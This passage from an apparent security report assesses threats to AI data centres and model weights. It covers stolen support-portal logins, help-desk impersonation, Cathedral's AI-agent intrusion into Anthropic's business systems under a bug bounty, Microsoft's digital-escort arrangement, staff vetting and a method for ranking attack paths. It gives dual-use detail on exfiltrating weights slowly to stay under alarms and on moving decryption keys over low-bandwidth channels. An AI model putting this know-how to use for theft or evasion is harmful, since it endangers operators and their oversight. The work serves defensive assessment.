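Attackers have stolen logins for portals of this kind. In February 2023, Bloomberg reported thefts from two of Asia's largest data centre operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in Singapore. Its source was the security firm Resecurity, which said it had infiltrated the hackers' group. According to the story as republished in The Columbian, the hackers had emails and passwords for the two companies' customer-support websites, and about 2,000 customers were affected. SC Media names Alibaba, Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Walmart among the customers.

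The hackers also took information that would help them pose as customers. According to CPO Magazine, the roughly 2,000 records from GDS included phone numbers and identity cards, which the company probably used to check who was contacting it. They also got into the mailbox GDS used for registering visitors, so they could register people themselves. CPO Magazine reports a further 1,210 customer records from ST Telemedia, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figure for both companies.

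The hackers logged in to at least five customers' accounts, including one belonging to China's main platform for trading foreign exchange and debt and four belonging to Indian customers. The hackers also reached internet-connected security cameras, according to TechRadar's *Logins for Apple data centers and others found online*. It is unclear what they did with the remaining logins, and there is no public evidence that they entered a building or reached a customer's servers.

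The operators' accounts differ from Resecurity's. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers compromised Asia-based data centers* reports that GDS confirmed a 2021 breach of a support website, while ST Telemedia found no evidence that its portal was compromised that year. Both said the stolen information posed no risk to customers' IT systems or data. *Singapore data centre says no data loss discovered after report on hackers* (Dissent, 2023) reports that ST Telemedia also said it had noticed no data loss and no effect on its portals.

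Those assurances don't address what someone can do with a support login. Even if a portal holds none of a tenant's data, it may let the tenant announce a visitor, order a cross-connect or ask remote-hands technicians to restart a server or remove a drive. TechRadar notes that the thieves could have used the stolen data to get physical access to servers. Technicians might have unknowingly helped them by carrying out what looked like a routine request.

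The passwords may also have kept working for a long time. GDS dates its breach to 2021, but customers did not have to change their logins until after the case reached China's computer emergency team on 24 January 2023.

A tenant can test how its landlord verifies requests by making a harmless but unusual one, such as asking remote hands to move a labelled dummy drive to the loading bay. If they move it without phoning the tenant first, anyone with the tenant's portal password could probably have a real drive moved.

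### Why attackers go to the help desk

A help desk restores access for people who can't log in, so its agents have to accept weaker proof of identity than the login requires. An administrator's account may need a password and a hardware key, but a caller who claims to have lost both can bypass the login if the agent registers a new key. On the made-up site described earlier, a help desk that could issue replacement hardware keys would need its own arrow to the jump server.

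Agents often verify callers by asking for personal details, and the GDS records contained such details. Old support tickets also help an impostor, because they show which equipment has been failing and who normally asks for repairs. SC Media says the data stolen in Asia came partly from ticketing and other help-desk systems.

The support agent is also under pressure to be quick. Managers commonly measure how many calls an agent closes, and a caller posing as an engineer locked out during a failed training run has a believable reason to hurry. Recognising the engineer's voice no longer gives much assurance, because AI tools can imitate a voice from a short recording.

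Responsibility is harder to assign when another company runs the help desk. In 2025 Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, its help-desk contractor. Clorox alleged that in August 2023 Cognizant's staff had reset passwords for an attacker without checking who was calling, and it put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk work that did not include managing cybersecurity.

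For ordinary accounts, a help-desk agent can verify a reset request by hanging up and calling the number already in the staff records, provided that a caller can't get that number changed first. Accounts that can reach the management network or the model weights need a stronger check. A colleague who knows the person could approve the reset through the colleague's own login, so that an impostor would have to deceive or compromise two people. The assessor should find out how resets are handled at night, when that colleague may be unavailable.

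### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Business software can often read a company's data without entering a password or presenting a hardware key each time. An employee or the IT department gives a sales or note-taking program permission to read the data, and the supplier receives a digital key that may work for months. Changing the employee's password may not cancel the digital key.

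In October 2026, the American security start-up Cathedral used weaknesses in outside business software to enter systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and other news articles reported that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours. The most detailed public information comes from a draft of Cathedral's own report, which The Washington Post reviewed.

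Cathedral said its agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, an office chat service. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the researchers had not reached its source code, its model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

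Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. The two companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved and what the result means.

| Point in dispute | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Agents found a way in within 12 hours | Researchers had already failed for several days to break Anthropic's own software |
| Conduct | It kept access to data to the minimum, following good research practice | It broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |
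| Meaning | Ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to present the case as they do. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and Yildirim writes that one of its founders, a former chief data officer at the Pentagon, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and told the newspaper that the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, managing connected outside software is hard for every company, but Anthropic could have done better.

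The two statements about difficulty are compatible because the direct attack failed after days of work, while the attack through a supplier succeeded in half a day.

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic disabled the software until the supplier had confirmed a fix, and has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws. But it is unclear how much the monitoring missed, and a day might have been enough for an intruder who wanted only salary records or an organisation chart.

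Neither account places Cathedral's agents inside a data centre, but what they reached could help someone else get in. Staff records and chat messages can reveal who administers which systems and who is on call, information an impostor needs before phoning a help desk. The assessor should also check whether any business system can change the permissions that control logins to the management network. Some companies create and remove staff accounts automatically from their human-resources software, so a false entry in a personnel file could produce a working login.

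An AI developer's suppliers have suppliers of their own. When unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, Tom's Hardware traced their access to a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. It traced that breach to an earlier one at another supplier, LiteLLM, and reported an allegation that fake security credentials from a third company, Delve, were behind the LiteLLM breach. Being able to use a model gives an intruder much less than having its weights would. But a list of Anthropic's direct suppliers would have included Mercor and might have missed LiteLLM and Delve.

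### Microsoft's digital escorts

Some outsiders have to work on sensitive systems, and the usual safeguard is to have someone watch them. In July 2025, the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica revealed how Microsoft had used this safeguard on cloud systems it ran for the US Defense Department.

The US Defense Department allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data, but many of Microsoft's engineers live elsewhere, including in China. From about 2016, Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the foreign engineers' commands for them. An engineer in China took on a support request, met an escort on a video call and briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system.

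The systems held data just below the "classified" level, including material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. The map of outside access would still need to include these engineers, because they wrote the commands and the escorts often could not judge what the commands did.

ProPublica found no proof that an engineer had misused the arrangement, but said it was difficult to know whether one had. Its reporting does not describe any access to classified systems.

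Insight Global, a contractor, employed about 50 of the escorts, who dealt with hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. One of its job advertisements offered pay from $18 an hour and required a "secret" security clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as desirable. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Insight Global said it checks candidates' technical skills and trains them.

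Microsoft pointed to other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox, though it wouldn't explain in detail how Lockbox works. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said audit logs and training left only minimal risk. The escort's ignorance would matter less if those controls examined every command before it ran, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

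Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts, but its security plan for the department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention China or foreign engineers. The department's former chief information officer said he had not known about the arrangement, even though it had gone through an official authorisation with an outside auditor. A tenant reading its cloud operator's certificates could be just as unaware of such an arrangement, so it has to ask directly which countries support staff work from and who writes the commands they run.

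ProPublica published its report on a Tuesday, and by Friday Microsoft had said it would stop using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. ProPublica reported that on the same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. ProPublica later found that Microsoft had also used its Chinese workforce to support other parts of the US government. In late August, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security.

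The rules that followed in September were narrower than Hegseth's statement. ProPublica reported that they ban suppliers from using China-based staff on the department's systems and require a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. Engineers in other countries can apparently still do the work if their employer keeps that record. The record will help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't give the escort the knowledge to stop a harmful command.

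### When the escort knows less than the engineer

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that was actually malicious, the escorts would have no idea. He maintained that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

An unskilled escort has to rely on the engineer's own explanation of the work, so the engineer is in effect supervising themselves. Almost every command is unfamiliar to the escort. If they blocked each one, repairs would stop and they would be told to be more cooperative. After a few thousand harmless commands, they get used to pasting them in without question. Training helps only to a degree, because the work ranges from firewalls to storage faults, and the escort who spoke to ProPublica said nobody could learn enough to cover it all.

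NIST's guidance on maintenance already called for escorts who were fully cleared, had the right access permissions and were "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts had the clearance but were often not technically qualified.

A guard who accompanies a cooling engineer in a data hall can keep the engineer away from other racks, count the parts that go in and out, and notice someone photographing labels. But once the engineer plugs a laptop into a coolant distribution unit, the guard sees only a screen of text. Some of these units also connect to the management network, which the engineer might then reach without the guard noticing.

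Erickson said an escort provides a recording and a witness but doesn't prevent a developer from doing bad things. The recording and witness may deter people who fear being caught, but they are weak protection for model weights, because identifying the thief doesn't get a copied file back.

One remedy is to have different people review the work and watch it being done. A qualified engineer reviews the planned commands the day before and approves a file with a known cryptographic fingerprint. The escort then only has to check that the visitor runs that file and nothing else, which takes little technical skill. This works for planned maintenance, but not for a fault that nobody understands yet, because the visitor has to experiment. For such faults, the operator needs an escort who could have done at least part of the work.

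### Five levels of vetting and the two-person rule

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a more demanding scheme. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, depending on access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. External developers get levels too. A separate document sets out the full definitions, but the draft gives these main features:

| Level | Access or vetting | Obligations |
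|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access; baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits, as for SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer vetting and monitoring than SenL-2 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their referees | Also giving notice of travel, and accepting that some actions need two people's approval |
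| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights; interviews as for SenL-4, checks repeated every 13 months, intensive monitoring | Also special procedures for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the job |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones, without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and their actions must be logged. Interlocking double doors at each entrance stop an outsider from slipping in behind someone with a badge.

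Sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a foreign intelligence service. If managers paired employees at random, about one pair in a million would have two willing members. The odds are higher when the same colleagues always work together, because they become friends and a spy who has recruited one can use that person to approach the other. Rotating the pairs, which NIST suggests, brings the odds closer to one in a million. Rotation doesn't help if neither person understands the work, since a vendor's engineer could then mislead both.

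The rule is a small expense for a site worth billions of dollars. The site described earlier, with 100,000 accelerators, averages about 27 repairs a day. If outside engineers did them all at an hour each, with two SenL-5 staff watching every one, the watching would take 378 working hours a week, or about 11 full-time jobs. Recruiting is harder, because those 11 people must pass the vetting and understand the repairs, and the site may be far from any city. Once a company has found them, it may do better to have them carry out the simpler repairs themselves.

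Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states, and list this first among their open questions. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", the draft's name for a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, so it can't search an intelligence agency's files for an applicant's name. Someone who lies on the private form risks their job, whereas lying on the government's form is a crime.

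Companies can't simply apply for clearances instead. According to a later RAND study of personnel vetting, an applicant for a US clearance needs a government agency as sponsor and duties that require classified information. A technician who replaces accelerators on a commercial site normally has neither. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may have to seek classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers. Clearances would still not be enough, because they are not evidence of technical skill, as the case of Microsoft's escorts showed.

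Vetting also creates files worth stealing. ProPublica describes a theft, attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, that exposed personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances. The theft began with an attack on a government contractor. If an AI company keeps records of its custodians' debts, travel and foreign relatives in one place, a foreign intelligence service that stole them could use them to choose whom to recruit. The company should not keep those files in ordinary human-resources software, the kind of system Cathedral's agents entered.

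### Labour, privacy and nationality

Microsoft argued for using foreign engineers partly because of labour costs. Indy Crowley, who presented the company's case to the government, told ProPublica that Defense Department officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley said the extra labour would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. Escorts also let Microsoft enter the market faster, according to Nair.

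That argument looks weaker after Microsoft stopped using engineers in China within days of the story, at least for Defense Department work. Replacing every foreign engineer would be a much larger change, so the episode doesn't show that Crowley's estimate was wrong. The problem is worse for AI data centres, because only a few specialists may know a new coolant unit or accelerator rack. If none of them has passed the vetting, the operator has to either leave the cluster idle or make an exception. It should decide who can grant exceptions before anything breaks down, and move the most valuable weights off the affected machines before giving an unvetted specialist access.

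Crowley also asked a federal official whether only US citizens had worked on software that other suppliers, such as IBM, sold to the government. The official couldn't say for certain. Crowley's question about where code comes from is fair, but an operator can test a finished update on a spare machine before installing it, whereas a command pasted during a live support session takes effect at once.

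Privacy law limits how closely a company can watch the people it vets. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they describe is feasible in California and Illinois, where they single out three statutes. California has a general privacy act that covers employees' data and a separate act that regulates background checks. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which many door readers use, and lets people sue over violations. A contractor such as a cleaning company may also be unable or unwilling to share an employee's file with its customer, who then learns only that the employee passed a check the customer did not design.

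These laws mostly require notice, consent and a reason for keeping the data, so they restrict the scheme but generally don't forbid it. They also give an operator a reason to limit intensive monitoring to the few people who handle weights. For example, a cleaner who never enters the protected rooms doesn't need to report foreign friends.

Nationality is the most contested question. Erickson told ProPublica that he had no reason to suspect someone more because of their country of origin, and saw no extra threat from Microsoft's employees abroad. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, warned that Chinese authorities have broad powers to collect data, and that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

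Daum's argument is strongest for people who live and work in China, where the authorities can pressure them directly. It is weaker for someone who left years ago, though the government may still threaten their relatives at home. The Pentagon's September rule applied to staff based in China, which fits the danger better than a rule based on citizenship would.

A private company also has less freedom than the Pentagon in choosing staff. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin or, for citizens and many permanent immigrants, by citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how to vet staff in offices abroad.

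Just Security, an American online journal of law and policy, recommends that AI companies use technology control plans rather than bar foreign researchers or ignore the risk. Firms in other industries have used these plans for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. A plan includes vetting and sets out what each person may use and how the company keeps them away from the rest.

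Control plans don't depend on guessing a person's loyalty from their nationality, and they work equally well against a bribed citizen. They are less convincing for jobs that can't be divided. Under any plan, a management-network administrator can reach almost everything, and so can the engineer who repairs the management servers. For those few jobs, an operator needs the most thorough vetting it can lawfully do and a second person who understands the work.

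## Ranking the ways in

A map of a large site can show hundreds of attack paths, and no operator has the money or staff to close them all at once. The assessor has to decide which to close first, based on who is attacking, what they want and whether each path can get them to it.

### Scoring a path

One simple method gives each path five scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is always worst for the defender.

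| Score | Question | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starters | How many attackers of this class could start the path? | Hardly any | Almost all |
| Ease | How little effort would it take them? | Years of work | A few days |
| Reach | How much of the site does it open before they have to break into something else? | One unimportant device | Nearly everything |
| Concealment | How likely are they to get what they want before anyone notices? | Very unlikely | Very likely |
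| Consequence | How much damage would success do? | A nuisance | Loss of the best model or months of downtime |

Multiplying the scores gives a total between 1 and 3,125. One very low score pulls the total down, which makes sense because a path that hardly anyone can use is a small danger even if it could do great damage. The method is rough because a score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so the ranking matters more than the totals.

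Suppose an AI company keeps its own servers in a rented hall and has encrypted most of its drives. This made-up site has five weaknesses:

- Stolen support login: criminals are selling the company's password for the landlord's support portal, through which it can ask remote hands to remove a drive.
- Unpatched VPN gateway: the gateway to the office network has a flaw that became public a month ago.
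- Exposed management controller: one model server's controller is reachable from the internet and gives a password verifier to anyone who asks.
- Building-system flaw: the cooling controller has a known flaw, and an attacker can reach it through the maintenance firm's remote connection. It has no link to the computer networks.
- Implanted part: someone altered a server's network card before delivery.

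The criminal group is in RAND's class OC3, and the state's operation is in OC5, the highest class. All the scores below are illustrative judgements about an invented site, and another assessor could reasonably change many of them by a point.

For the criminal group:

| Path | Starters | Ease | Reach | Concealment | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 720 |
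| Support login | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 600 |
| Management controller | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 576 |
| Building-system flaw | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 144 |
| Implanted part | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

For the state:

| Path | Starters | Ease | Reach | Concealment | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1,600 |
| VPN gateway | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1,500 |
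| Implanted part | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 600 |
| Support login | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 500 |
| Building-system flaw | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 256 |

Four of the ten pairs switch order. The management controller moves above the VPN gateway and the support login, and the implanted part moves above the support login and the building-system flaw.

The implanted part ranks higher for a state, which may be able to get at a shipment, than for a criminal group, which would rarely have the means or the patience. The support login ranks lower for a state because a spy usually wants the owner never to discover the theft, and the portal's log, the technician's memory and the empty slot in the rack could all reveal it. A criminal only has to go unnoticed until the drive leaves the building.

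Changing a single score can alter some of these positions. If the controller's concealment score for the state were 3, its total would fall to 1,200 and the gateway would come first. An assessor can test the whole list by moving each score up and down by one point. No single change of this size moves any other path above the state's first two, or either of the criminal group's last two paths above any of its first three. The order within each of these sets of paths is much less certain.

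Adding the scores would be a mistake. For the criminal group, the implanted part would get 15 points and the building-system flaw 14, although almost no criminal group could implant one. Averaging the two tables would also be a mistake, because the result would describe an attacker who doesn't exist. A company worried about both attackers should keep a separate list for each.

A flaw's published severity score can't replace this exercise, because it doesn't account for the site around the flaw. The flaws in Vertiv's battery cards scored 9.8 out of 10, but a card that connects to nothing else threatens only the power supply. The temperature monitor with two network cards, which opened a route to the weights in an earlier example, had no published flaw and so no score. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues for setting priorities by known exploitation, exposure and business impact.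 CISA has told federal agencies to weigh similar factors, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The advice is sound, though VulnCheck benefits from it because it sells data on which flaws attackers exploit.

### Can the path carry the prize?

A thief also has to get the model out. The time this takes is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The trillion-weight model in earlier examples used one byte per weight. Developers often store two bytes per weight, which would make the model 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief can shrink the files before transferring them. Lossless compression, which keeps every weight exact, might make them 30% smaller. Rounding each weight to fewer bits shrinks them further, but the model loses some quality.

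| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, with 30% lossless compression | 1.4 TB | 13 days | 3.1 hours |
| Weights rounded to one byte | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Weights rounded to half a byte | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |
| Changes from fine-tuning a public model | 2 GB (assumed) | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
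| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Almost instant | Almost instant |

Compression makes the theft up to four times faster here. But to compress the files, the intruder has to read and process all 2 terabytes inside the site, which gives the defender another chance to notice the theft.

A patient attacker doesn't need a fast connection. Dwell time is the period between an intruder's entry and their discovery. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days across all Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage. Sending 2 terabytes of weights over 122 days takes only 1.5 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a video call, or 16 gigabytes a day. Rounding each weight to half a byte would reduce that to 4 gigabytes a day.

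An alarm set for high transfer speeds would miss a slow transfer. An alarm that tracks the total data a server has sent out over several months has a better chance of catching it. The size of the weights is therefore much less of an obstacle to a spy who can take months than to a criminal who wants them quickly.

The assessor should ask separately whether each path can be used to copy the model, change it or stop it. For the made-up site, the answers might be:

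| Path | Copy 2 TB of weights | Change the model | Stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support login | Yes, on removed drives, if they are unencrypted | Unlikely | Yes, by asking technicians to switch servers off |
| VPN gateway | Yes, if the intruder gets from the office network to the weights | Yes, with write access | Yes, with further access |
| Management controller | Yes, through the server's own network or a typical 1-gigabit management port | Yes | Yes |
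| Building-system flaw | No | No | Yes |
| Implanted part | Only if it can send data through the site's network | Yes, if it can alter data or memory | Yes |

The building-system flaw drops off both lists if the attacker wants to steal the weights, but stays on them if the goal is disruption. In that case, it may deserve more attention than its total suggests, because a dense rack can overheat within seconds.

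A path too slow to carry the weights may still carry the key that decrypts them. Even a building's serial line, at 9,600 bits per second, could carry a 32-byte key in about a fortieth of a second. A thief would also need the encrypted file, which might come from a stolen backup drive or a wiretap on a link between sites. Two paths that each look minor can therefore be serious together, so the assessor should list keys as separate targets on the map.

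Ideas are even easier to take. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance. An employee can give away one of these techniques in a conversation, and limits on network traffic would not prevent it.

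Tampering does not require a large outbound transfer, because a program of a few kilobytes can change weights where they are stored. To rank a path for tampering, the assessor should ask whether it gives write access to the weights, the training data or the software, and whether a change would survive when the server next loads a clean copy.

### What the breach reports found

The scores above are guesses, but the breach reports offer some evidence on the more common paths. The telecommunications company Verizon collects incident data from almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents from late 2024 to late 2025. More than 22,000 were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Mandiant uses only its own 2025 investigations,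 which took more than 500,000 hours.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6%, email only |
| Stolen or guessed logins | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving someone in a live exchange | 6% | 11%, by voice |
| An earlier break-in, often by another group | Not listed separately | 10% |

The login figure in Mandiant's column comes from SecurityWeek. Verizon's shares for flaws and logins are based on 19,905 breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. Mandiant's shares cover only cases where investigators could identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

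Software flaws were the most common way in, at just under a third of cases, in two samples gathered by different methods. This supports putting the unpatched gateway near the top of both lists, though the category covers flaws in every kind of software.

The 13% figure understates the importance of stolen logins. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that attackers abused logins at some stage in 39% of breaches. In many cases, they got in another way and then used a password they found inside.

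The fall in logins as a first way in, from 22% to 13% in a year, is also partly due to a change in counting. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that in 2026 Verizon began to list pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to gain trust, as a separate way in. Adding pretexting's 6% back would bring logins to 19%, still well below the figure for flaws.

Verizon's 2025 and 2026 figures on network devices are fairly consistent, though they seem to conflict. In the 2026 data, attackers hit servers in 84% of cases and network devices in 5%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In the 2025 edition, exploited flaws were the first way in for 20% of breaches, and DomainTools reports that 22% of the exploited flaws were in VPN and other edge devices. Flaws in edge devices were therefore the first way in for 4.4% of all breaches (22% of 20%).

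The average also doesn't show who attacks these devices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage groups deliberately target VPNs and routers, which usually can't run security software. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, malware that runs on such devices, stayed for an average of 393 days. This is good evidence for giving the gateway a concealment score of 4 when the attacker is a state.

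Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This isn't the share of breaches that came through suppliers' staff or logins. TechTarget lists three situations that Verizon counts:

- The attacker used a supplier's product inside the victim's own systems, for example by exploiting a flaw in it.
- The attacker broke into a supplier that held the victim's data.
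- The attacker broke into a supplier and moved from there into the victim's systems.

Verizon could therefore count a break-in through an unpatched VPN gateway under the same heading as one through a stolen support login. The 48% figure shows that dependence on outside companies is a common factor in breaches, but not which of those two paths should rank first.

Neither report lists building systems or hardware implants among the leading ways in. For implants, that may mean only that nobody found them.

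### Why an AI site may differ from the average

Few of the victims in general breach data resemble an AI data centre. About a third of the breaches in Verizon's data were at small and medium-sized businesses, where every attacker with a recorded motive wanted money. The information sector, which includes companies that run data centres, had 1,099 breaches, or about 5% of the total. Espionage was a motive in 16% of that sector's breaches, compared with 71% at utilities. An AI company with a strategically important model may attract a mix of attackers more like a utility's, in which case the list for state attackers would deserve more weight.

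Verizon's definition of a breach also excludes most disruption. If an attacker stopped the cooling but took no data, Verizon would count that as an incident and leave it out of the breach percentages. An operator who ranked building systems by those percentages would badly underrate them.

Mandiant's percentages probably undercount spies who stay hidden for a long time. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so if an intruder is discovered after 393 days, the record of the entry was deleted about 300 days earlier. Investigators often can't identify the way in, so the case is left out of the table. This bias is strongest for careful state attackers, whom AI companies most need to understand.

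The percentages also depend on which weaknesses victims leave unfixed. The organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. An AI company that installs urgent updates within days makes the most common way in harder to use, so its next intrusion is more likely to begin with a login, a supplier or a flaw nobody knew about.

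General breach data is most useful for the criminal group's list, because criminals tend to attack AI companies with the methods they use on everyone else. An assessor has to rely more on experts for the state's list.

### How RAND's experts scored attacks

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories that range from unauthorised code to bribery and military takeover. The researchers estimated how feasible each attack was, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff from leading AI companies.

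Each attack has a score from 1 to 5 for each of RAND's five attacker classes. The score is a rough estimate of the chance that one real operation by an attacker of that class would succeed. An attack succeeds if it moves the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection, but when an attack targets a particular defence, they assumed that the company had it.

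These definitions limit how far an assessor can reuse RAND's numbers. A well-protected site should score lower than RAND's imagined victim on many attacks. RAND's number also combines factors that the five-score method separates, including whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND's number leaves out the size of the damage.

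An operation with a low score can still pose a high risk over time if attackers repeat it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attackers make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Cheap attacks that criminals can repeat every week should therefore rank higher than they would on the odds of a single attempt.

Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for one or both state classes. So the rankings for criminals and states differ in RAND's study, as they do in the made-up example.

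The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed more about physical access, supply chains and human spies, and especially about side channels and states with large stocks of unknown flaws. The scores for a state using an implanted part are therefore among the least certain in the tables above. RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because most of the advanced state operations its national security experts knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse a tool it has already built at little extra cost, so the cost of developing the tool is a poor guide to the effort of another attack.

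The 2024 scores are now old, and RAND warned at the time that some might change substantially. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, repeats the list of attacks with small differences and covers malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

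Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks on algorithmic know-how. Their participants rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. A company that values its research methods above its weights should therefore rank people higher as a way in than they are ranked in the tables above.

### Most used and most neglected

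IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and named three neglected techniques: side-channel attacks, tampering with hardware before installation, and getting model weights out of the building after reaching them. Neither Verizon nor Mandiant reports any of these among the leading ways attackers get in.

The lists differ because they were compiled for different purposes. A breach report shows how attackers got into the victims it studied. IAPS was looking for places where defence most needs to improve, and gave priority to problems that are unique to AI hardware, need a state's capabilities or depend on several suppliers. An unpatched VPN gateway was unlikely to meet those criteria, however many intruders use one.

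Suppose attackers try a site's VPN gateway 100 times in a year and the operator stops 98 attempts. They also try to plant two altered parts, and the operator stops neither. Two attacks then succeed by each path, even though attackers try the gateway far more often. Additional spending might do more good on checking parts, if a cheap check exists. But if the operator stopped maintaining the gateway to focus on parts, the number of successful attacks through the gateway could rise to 100.

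Which ranking is more useful also depends on the reader. An operator can update its gateway this week but can't redesign a chip that leaks radio signals. Governments and chip makers can pay for research into such leaks, and IAPS wrote its recommendations for policymakers. For an operator, the list of most-used ways in is usually the better guide to this month's work, and the list of neglected ones is usually better for deciding what to ask of suppliers and what to include in the design of its next site.

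IAPS's third technique is a last step, not a way in. However they got in, an intruder might send the weights out through the main network, the management network or a covert channel. Blocking those exits would therefore make several of the paths in the example less useful for theft. It wouldn't stop a technician from carrying out an unencrypted drive, and it would do little against tampering.

### How AI-assisted discovery changes the order

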